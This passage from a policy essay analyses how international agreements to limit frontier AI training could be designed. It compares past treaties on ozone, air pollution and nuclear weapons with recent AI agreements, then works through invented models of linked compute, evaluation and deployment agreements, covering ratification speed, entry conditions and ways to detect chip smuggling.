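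Some AI companies hope to use AI to work out how to make stronger models safe. If that works, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve the problem and trustworthy enough to rely on, but they concede that the approach might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

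Others would focus on defences, such as better protection against cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues support this but think that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, will remain much cheaper to carry out than to stop. Even where defences eventually work, attackers may get the new tools first.

People who fear authoritarian government also worry about the powers needed to enforce a ban. Scher and colleagues answer that whoever controlled superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector, and that an agreement would give societies time to prepare. That is a reason to accept some monitoring, but researchers would still be unprotected if their government used the rules to silence critics. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and openness, but these would be hardest to secure in countries that already lack them.

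Others argue that the draft is too weak because it allows AI chips to exist. A state that broke the agreement could start training almost at once, but if members had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, it might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues allow the chips so that people can keep using existing AI models, and they rely on inspectors to notice a violation in time.

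## The cases compared, with a worked example of three linked agreements

No government has accepted an international limit on AI training, so anyone designing one has to learn from looser AI agreements and from treaties on ozone, air pollution and nuclear weapons. The table compares these and rates their stringency on precision, required change, monitoring and enforcement, in that order. The ratings are rough judgements. Required change is the hardest to rate because the same duty can require large changes from one state and none from another.

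| Agreement and subject | Stringency | Entry condition | Benefit kept from outsiders | Time to entry into force | Important absentees | Compliance record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention, 1985: ozone research | Low, low, low, none | 20 ratifications | None | 3.5 years | None | Little to violate |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987: CFCs and similar chemicals | High, high, medium, high | 11 ratifications with two thirds of 1986 consumption | Trade in the chemicals, and a fund for poorer members | 1.3 years | None | World has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances |
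| Kigali Amendment, 2016: HFCs | High, high, medium, medium | 20 ratifications | Trade in HFCs, but only from 2033 | 2.2 years | 22 parties to the protocol, including Iran, Kazakhstan and Ukraine | Almost all met their first targets, but HFC-23 reports do not match measurements |
| LRTAP convention, 1979: European air pollution | Low, low, medium, none | A set number of ratifications | None | 3.3 years | Few | Little to violate |
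| LRTAP pollution protocols, 1985–1999 | Medium to high, varies, medium, low | 16 ratifications each | None | 2.2 to 5.9 years | Vary (the UK, the US and Poland for the first sulphur protocol) | Emissions fell, partly for other reasons |
| NPT and basic safeguards, 1968: nuclear weapons | High, varies, medium, medium | The US, the UK, the Soviet Union and 40 others | Most nuclear imports, fully only since 1992 | 1.7 years | India, Israel, Pakistan | Few violations, but serious ones |
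| Additional Protocol, 1997: wider nuclear inspection | High, medium, high, low | Separate for each state | Some enrichment technology | Separate for each state | Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria | IAEA fully satisfied about 75 states |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975: nuclear exports | High, medium, low, none | None | A say in the export rules | Not a treaty | India, Israel, Pakistan | Exception for India, disputed Chinese sales to Pakistan |
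| CTBT, 1996: nuclear tests | High, low for most, high, low | 44 named states | None | Not in force after 30 years | The US, China, Russia, India and five others | Ten tests since 1996, none by a state that had ratified |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024: AI and human rights | Low, low, low, none | 5 ratifications, 3 by Council members | Almost none | Not in force after 27 months | China and India; the US, the UK and Japan have only signed | None yet |
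| Testing network, 2024: AI evaluation | Low, low, none, none | None | Joint tests | Not a treaty | China, India | No clear duties to check |
| Pax Silica, 2025: AI supply chain | Low, low, none, none | None | Investment projects and working groups | Not a treaty | Canada, China | No clear duties to check |
| Carolina Principles, 2026: new technologies | Low, low, none, none | None | None | Not a treaty | None in the G20 | No clear duties to check |
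| Call for Control, 2026: frontier models | Low, medium, none, none | None | None | Not a treaty | The US, China, France, India, Japan, the UK | Too recent |

### Patterns and exceptions

Looser agreements usually have more members than stricter ones on the same subject. The air pollution convention has more parties than any of its protocols, and more states accept basic nuclear safeguards than the Additional Protocol. But the Montreal Protocol gained members faster than the looser Vienna Convention, and the Council of Europe's loose AI convention has only one ratification.

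The Kigali Amendment is both strict and popular, perhaps because its members do not all start at once. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), rich countries began their cuts in 2019 and one group of developing countries in 2024, while another group will begin in 2028. All must cut by 80 or 85%, with deadlines from 2036 to 2047. This fits Gilligan's argument that strict duties need not reduce membership if members can accept different ones. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of world trade rules, notes that the few comparisons across agreements have found little sign of a trade-off between strictness and membership.

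Nearly every state has joined the Montreal Protocol and the NPT, both of which deny non-members something valuable. However, most states joined the NPT before nuclear suppliers fully required membership, and 179 states, most of which had no plans to test nuclear weapons, have ratified the test ban without any material reward. Rewards matter more for states that would otherwise lose by joining, and an agreement usually needs those states most.

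They are also the states most often missing. India, Israel and Pakistan are not in the NPT, and the United States and China have not joined the Call for Control. The ozone case is the main exception, because the largest users of CFCs ratified early, but they could expect affordable substitutes.

Treaties that needed a modest number of ratifications took effect within six years. The AI convention, which needs only five, could still do so. The test ban has been held up for three decades because a long list of named states must ratify it. The NPT also required ratification by named states, but there were only three, and the requirement did not hold it up.

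Most of the good compliance records belong to agreements that required little, and even the Montreal Protocol's members have rarely punished anyone. In 1992 they agreed on a procedure for handling violations. At a meeting in November 2025, they used it to suspend North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other members, the first suspension of its kind, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). At the same meeting, members could not agree on who should sit on the committee that reviews possible violations, and they did not fill the seats until the following July. If an AI agreement relied on a similar committee to stop a dangerous training run, the committee would probably act too late.

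### An invented set of three agreements

Governments could set the strictest duties for compute, where only a few states matter and members have something to withhold, and ask less of the much larger group of states that only use AI.

| | Compute | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stringency | Strict | Moderately strict | Loose |
| Main duty | Register large groups of AI chips and report training runs above a set size 30 days in advance | Test frontier models for a common list of dangerous abilities before release | Give people a way to complain about harmful decisions made with AI |
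| Monitoring | Inspectors visit the largest data centres | National institutes run the tests, and another member's institute repeats some of them | Each state reports every two years |
| Enforcement | Members pause chip deliveries to a violator | Members publish violations, and delay chip deliveries after repeated ones | None |
| Benefit | Advanced chips from other members | Recognition of test results abroad, and help with testing for poorer members | Shared advice |

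Chips would be a strong incentive for almost every state that does not make its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. China would therefore gain a lot from secure chip deliveries, if American officials were willing to allow them.

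Bernauer and colleagues found that environmental treaties attracted more members when they sent disputes to an outside body such as the International Court of Justice. Elaborate procedures inside the treaty made no significant difference. Neither did requiring unanimous decisions, although unanimity protects each state from being outvoted. Designers of the evaluation agreement could therefore let a majority update its list of tests without obviously losing members. But states may care more about a veto when the votes concern their most valuable companies, so a narrow power to update tests would be safer than a general one.

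### How long half the states would take to join

As a baseline for a rough estimate of speed, suppose each eligible state has a 10% chance of ratifying the loose deployment agreement in any year. This figure is invented. After t years, the share of states that have not joined is 0.9ᵗ. Half have joined when 0.9ᵗ = 0.5, so t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.9, or about 6.6 years.

The adjustments for strictness and assistance come from Spilker and Koubi's study of environmental treaties. They apply to the odds, meaning the chance that a state ratifies in a given year divided by the chance that it does not. A 10% chance gives odds of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.111. A hard treaty multiplies the odds by 0.76, and assistance to developing countries multiplies them by 1.73. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a yearly chance.

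| Agreement | Odds | Yearly chance | Years until half have joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.111 | 10% | 6.6 |
| Hard | 0.111 × 0.76 = 0.084 | 7.8% | about 8.5 |
| Hard, with assistance | 0.084 × 1.73 = 0.146 | 12.7% | 5.1 |

On these assumptions, strictness adds about two years to the wait, but the hard agreement with assistance still gains members faster than the loose one without it.

The baseline is plausible for a fairly popular treaty. The Kigali Amendment gained 127 of 198 possible parties in five years, equivalent to a steady yearly chance of joining of about 19%. About a third of the world's states had the Additional Protocol in force after roughly seven years, equivalent to about 6%. But the average in Spilker and Koubi's data was below 1%, partly because states that never join a treaty stay in the data every year. With a baseline of 1%, the three waits would be 69, 91 and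 53 years. The comparison between the agreements is therefore more informative than the number of years.

The subject of a treaty could cancel the benefit of assistance. Spilker and Koubi found that treaties on global public goods, which benefit states whether or not they join, had about 42% lower odds of ratification than treaties on domestic public goods. Protection from a dangerous AI model is a global public good. If the 10% baseline describes a treaty with mainly domestic benefits, it would take about eight and a half years for half the states to join a hard AI agreement with assistance. This is the same time estimated for a hard agreement without assistance before adjusting for the treaty's subject.

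Assuming a constant yearly chance of ratification is also a simplification. In the same study, a state's odds of ratifying fell by about a quarter from one year to the next soon after a treaty opened, while each additional country that had ratified raised them by about 2%. A treaty can therefore keep growing if enough states join early, but otherwise it may stall long before half of them have joined. Assistance given early would help more than the same amount spread over many years.

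### What linking changes

The estimate treats each decision to ratify as separate, but linked agreements are meant to connect these decisions. An example with three invented states shows what a link can do. Each number is what a state gains or loses by joining an agreement, leaving aside any effect on the others.

| State | Compute | Evaluation | Deployment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which needs foreign chips | 5 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
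| B, which makes its own chips and has leading developers | 1 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| C, which plans large data centres and wants no limits on them | −4 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

Without a link, each state joins only the agreements from which it gains. All three states join the deployment agreement, A and B join the compute agreement, and no state joins the evaluation agreement. If the agreements are all linked, each state must join all of them or none. A gains 4 and joins, but B would lose 1 and C would lose 3, so both stay out of everything, including the deployment agreement they wanted.

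A narrower rule could require members of the compute agreement to join the evaluation agreement, and leave the deployment agreement open to all. A gains 5 from compute and loses 2 from evaluation, so it joins all three. B would gain 1 from compute and lose 4 from evaluation, so it leaves compute but stays in deployment. C also stays in deployment.

| Rule | Members of compute | Members of evaluation | Members of deployment |
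|---|---|---|---|
| No link | A, B | None | A, B, C |
| All three or none | A | A | A |
| Compute requires evaluation | A | A | A, B, C |

The narrower link is better than all or nothing, because the compute and evaluation agreements keep the same members and the deployment agreement gains two. It isn't clearly better than no link, because it brings A into the evaluation agreement but drives B out of the compute agreement, and it lowers the states' combined gains from 11 units to 8.

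Those totals leave out the protection other states get from testing A's models, which is part of the reason for testing them. If B and C each gain x units from A's testing, the link is worthwhile when 8 + 2x is more than 11, so x must be above 1.5. B's departure from the compute agreement may also hurt A and C. If B's membership was worth 1 unit to each of them, x must be above 2.5.

B resembles a leading AI power, so losing it could ruin the compute agreement. Designers could avoid this by making chip deliveries, instead of membership, depend on evaluation. Suppose deliveries provide 4 of A's 5 units from compute but only 0.4 of B's single unit. A would get 2 units if it refused evaluation (1 from compute and 1 from deployment) and 4 if it joined all three agreements, so it still accepts the tests. B refuses the tests and gives up its deliveries but stays in the compute agreement for the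 remaining 0.6 units. The registry and inspections then cover both A and B.

The drawback is that the state with the leading developers avoids testing, while a state that needs its chips does not. Other governments might see this as another NPT, in which a few powers keep what they deny to everyone else. They might still prefer this arrangement to a compute agreement without B.

Assistance would be a simpler way than linking agreements to bring C into evaluation. C loses only 1 unit from testing, so help worth slightly more than that would be enough. B would need more than 4 units of help to join. Tests that revealed fewer of B's companies' secrets might reduce its loss using fewer resources than compensation would.

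Real gains would also change as other states joined. As with a trade ban, a chip benefit would grow with membership, because members can offer more when more of the suppliers have joined.

### When each agreement should take effect

An entry condition can require ratification by a set number of states, by states holding a set share of the world's computing capacity, or by named states. The speed estimate gives each state a 7.8% yearly chance of ratifying the hard treaty. If that treaty were open to 190 states, 20 would ratify in about 1.4 years. If it also required both the United States and China, and each had the same 7.8% chance, it would take about 15 years to reach even odds that both had ratified. The test ban requires 44 named states, which would take about 39 years even if each had a 10% yearly chance, so its long wait is unsurprising.

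Requiring a set number of states to join is therefore the fastest rule, but it could start a compute agreement whose members have almost no chips. Requiring members to hold a set share of computing capacity might prevent this, and a similar rule worked for CFCs, but capacity is so concentrated that the agreement could not start without one or two particular states. Whether members reach the required share also depends on how officials count capacity.

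| Way of counting | US share | Chinese share | China becomes necessary above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI compute has ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 90% |
| Location of large groups of chips, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 85% |
| Ownership by companies, end of 2025 | at least 71% | about 5% | about 95% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate from customs and production data, and the second from Epoch AI's earlier count of computing clusters (2025). Under all three methods, a rule requiring two thirds of capacity would let the United States bring the treaty into force alone.

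These shares are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad, but says nobody can know the figure within a narrow range. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of the country's compute. Owners would be unlikely to declare those chips, so a register could miss many.

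Figures from a fixed base year, as in the ozone rule, would soon be out of date. World AI capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the chips counted in the base year would make up about 9% of capacity two years later.

For the compute agreement, it would be more honest to name the United States and China as essential. The treaty would also need some of the states that supply chips, memory and chipmaking machines, but it could require any two of Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea rather than all three. If each state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, this condition would be met about 90% of the time, compared with 77% if all five states were essential. Taiwan would need a parallel arrangement, like its nuclear one.

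If the treaty names both powers, either can still block it. A clause could let states that have ratified apply the agreement provisionally among themselves after three years, if each consents. The United States would probably not consent without China, but other members could at least start the chip register.

The evaluation agreement could start with only one of the two powers. Together they have nearly all the frontier training compute in Poleg's chart, so either one would bring in many important developers. The agreement could take effect once eight states with working test institutes had ratified it, including at least one of the two powers, so neither could block it alone. But the power that joined first would have to test its models while its rival did not, so each might wait for the other.

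For the deployment agreement, a threshold of 20 ratifications is enough, because nearly every state has AI use to regulate. If each state had a 10% chance of ratifying each year, reaching 20 would take about a year. If the EU joined as one party, the agreement should specify how its ratification counts. Under Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the Ozone Secretariat, a regional organisation's ratification does not count in addition to those of its member states.

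The three agreements should not all have to take effect together. In the example of states A, B and C, B loses 1 unit if it ratifies all three. If the evaluation agreement cannot start without A and B, and all three agreements must start together, B can block them all by refusing evaluation. It then gets zero instead of losing 1, so it refuses. A misses out on the 4 units it would have gained from all three, and C misses out on the 2 it would have gained from deployment, even though both may have ratified the deployment agreement years before.

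B could also use its position to bargain. A would be better off paying B up to 4 units than letting the whole set fail, although B needs only slightly more than 1 to come out ahead. A powerful state might demand an exemption from testing instead of money, and the other members might grant it to save the agreements they already wanted.

Making one agreement's entry into force depend on another's has worked when the condition was easy to meet. The Montreal Protocol, the stricter agreement, could not take effect until the looser Vienna Convention had met its entry condition, which was 20 ratifications by any states. No single state could hold up either agreement. The convention entered into force in September 1988, according to the United Nations' *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), just over three months before the protocol.

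The AI agreements could follow the same order. The deployment and evaluation agreements would each take effect independently. The compute agreement's register and inspections could begin when its own condition was met. Chip deliveries could then be made to depend on evaluation one year after the evaluation agreement took effect. If that agreement never took effect, members would still have the register, but chip deliveries would not depend on evaluation.

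### How designers would notice failure

A treaty can have many members and still lack the states with the relevant capacity. By November 2026, 101 states had signed or joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), but no nuclear-armed state had. Tonga's ratification of the test ban in August 2026 raised the number of parties to 179, The Korea Times reported, but brought that treaty no closer to taking effect. It cannot take effect until certain named states ratify it, and the number still missing had risen from eight to nine since 2023, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, because Russia had withdrawn its ratification.

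Members of the compute agreement should therefore publish each year the share of world AI compute they cover, counted in more than one way. Without the United States and China, that share could not exceed about 18% by Epoch AI's latest estimate, even if every other state joined. Such a group might still matter if it included the main suppliers of chipmaking machines and memory, so members should also publish their share of the production of both.

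Companies could also move regulated work to states with looser duties, much as ByteDance already uses advanced chips in Malaysia. If this happened under the compute agreement, the share of new chips going to non-members would rise soon after inspections began. Companies also build data centres abroad for cheap electricity or local customers, so such a rise would not prove evasion. It would be more suspicious if a company moved only its largest training runs abroad.

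Trade records can expose some hidden movement of chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Officials could make this comparison regularly for every large importer. It would miss chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses over the internet, so cloud companies would also have to report their large customers. If a company moved its training abroad, members could apply the rules based on where it is headquartered.

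States may also join the deployment agreement and go no further. Some delay is normal, and the speed estimate gives a rough idea of how much. After five years, about 41% of eligible states would have joined the loose agreement and 33% a hard one without assistance, so the strict agreement would have roughly 80% as many members as the loose one. The European air pollution protocols have about 47% to 71% as many parties as their parent convention, decades after governments adopted them.

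If the evaluation agreement had only a third as many members as the deployment agreement after five years, slow parliaments would be an unlikely explanation. Designers would then need to know whether states lacked test institutes, which assistance could fix, or objected to the tests. They could use the deployment agreement's two-yearly reports to ask each government whether it plans to join the evaluation agreement and what is stopping it. The answers would arrive well before the ratification figures revealed a problem, though some governments would cite a lack of staff when they actually objected to the tests.
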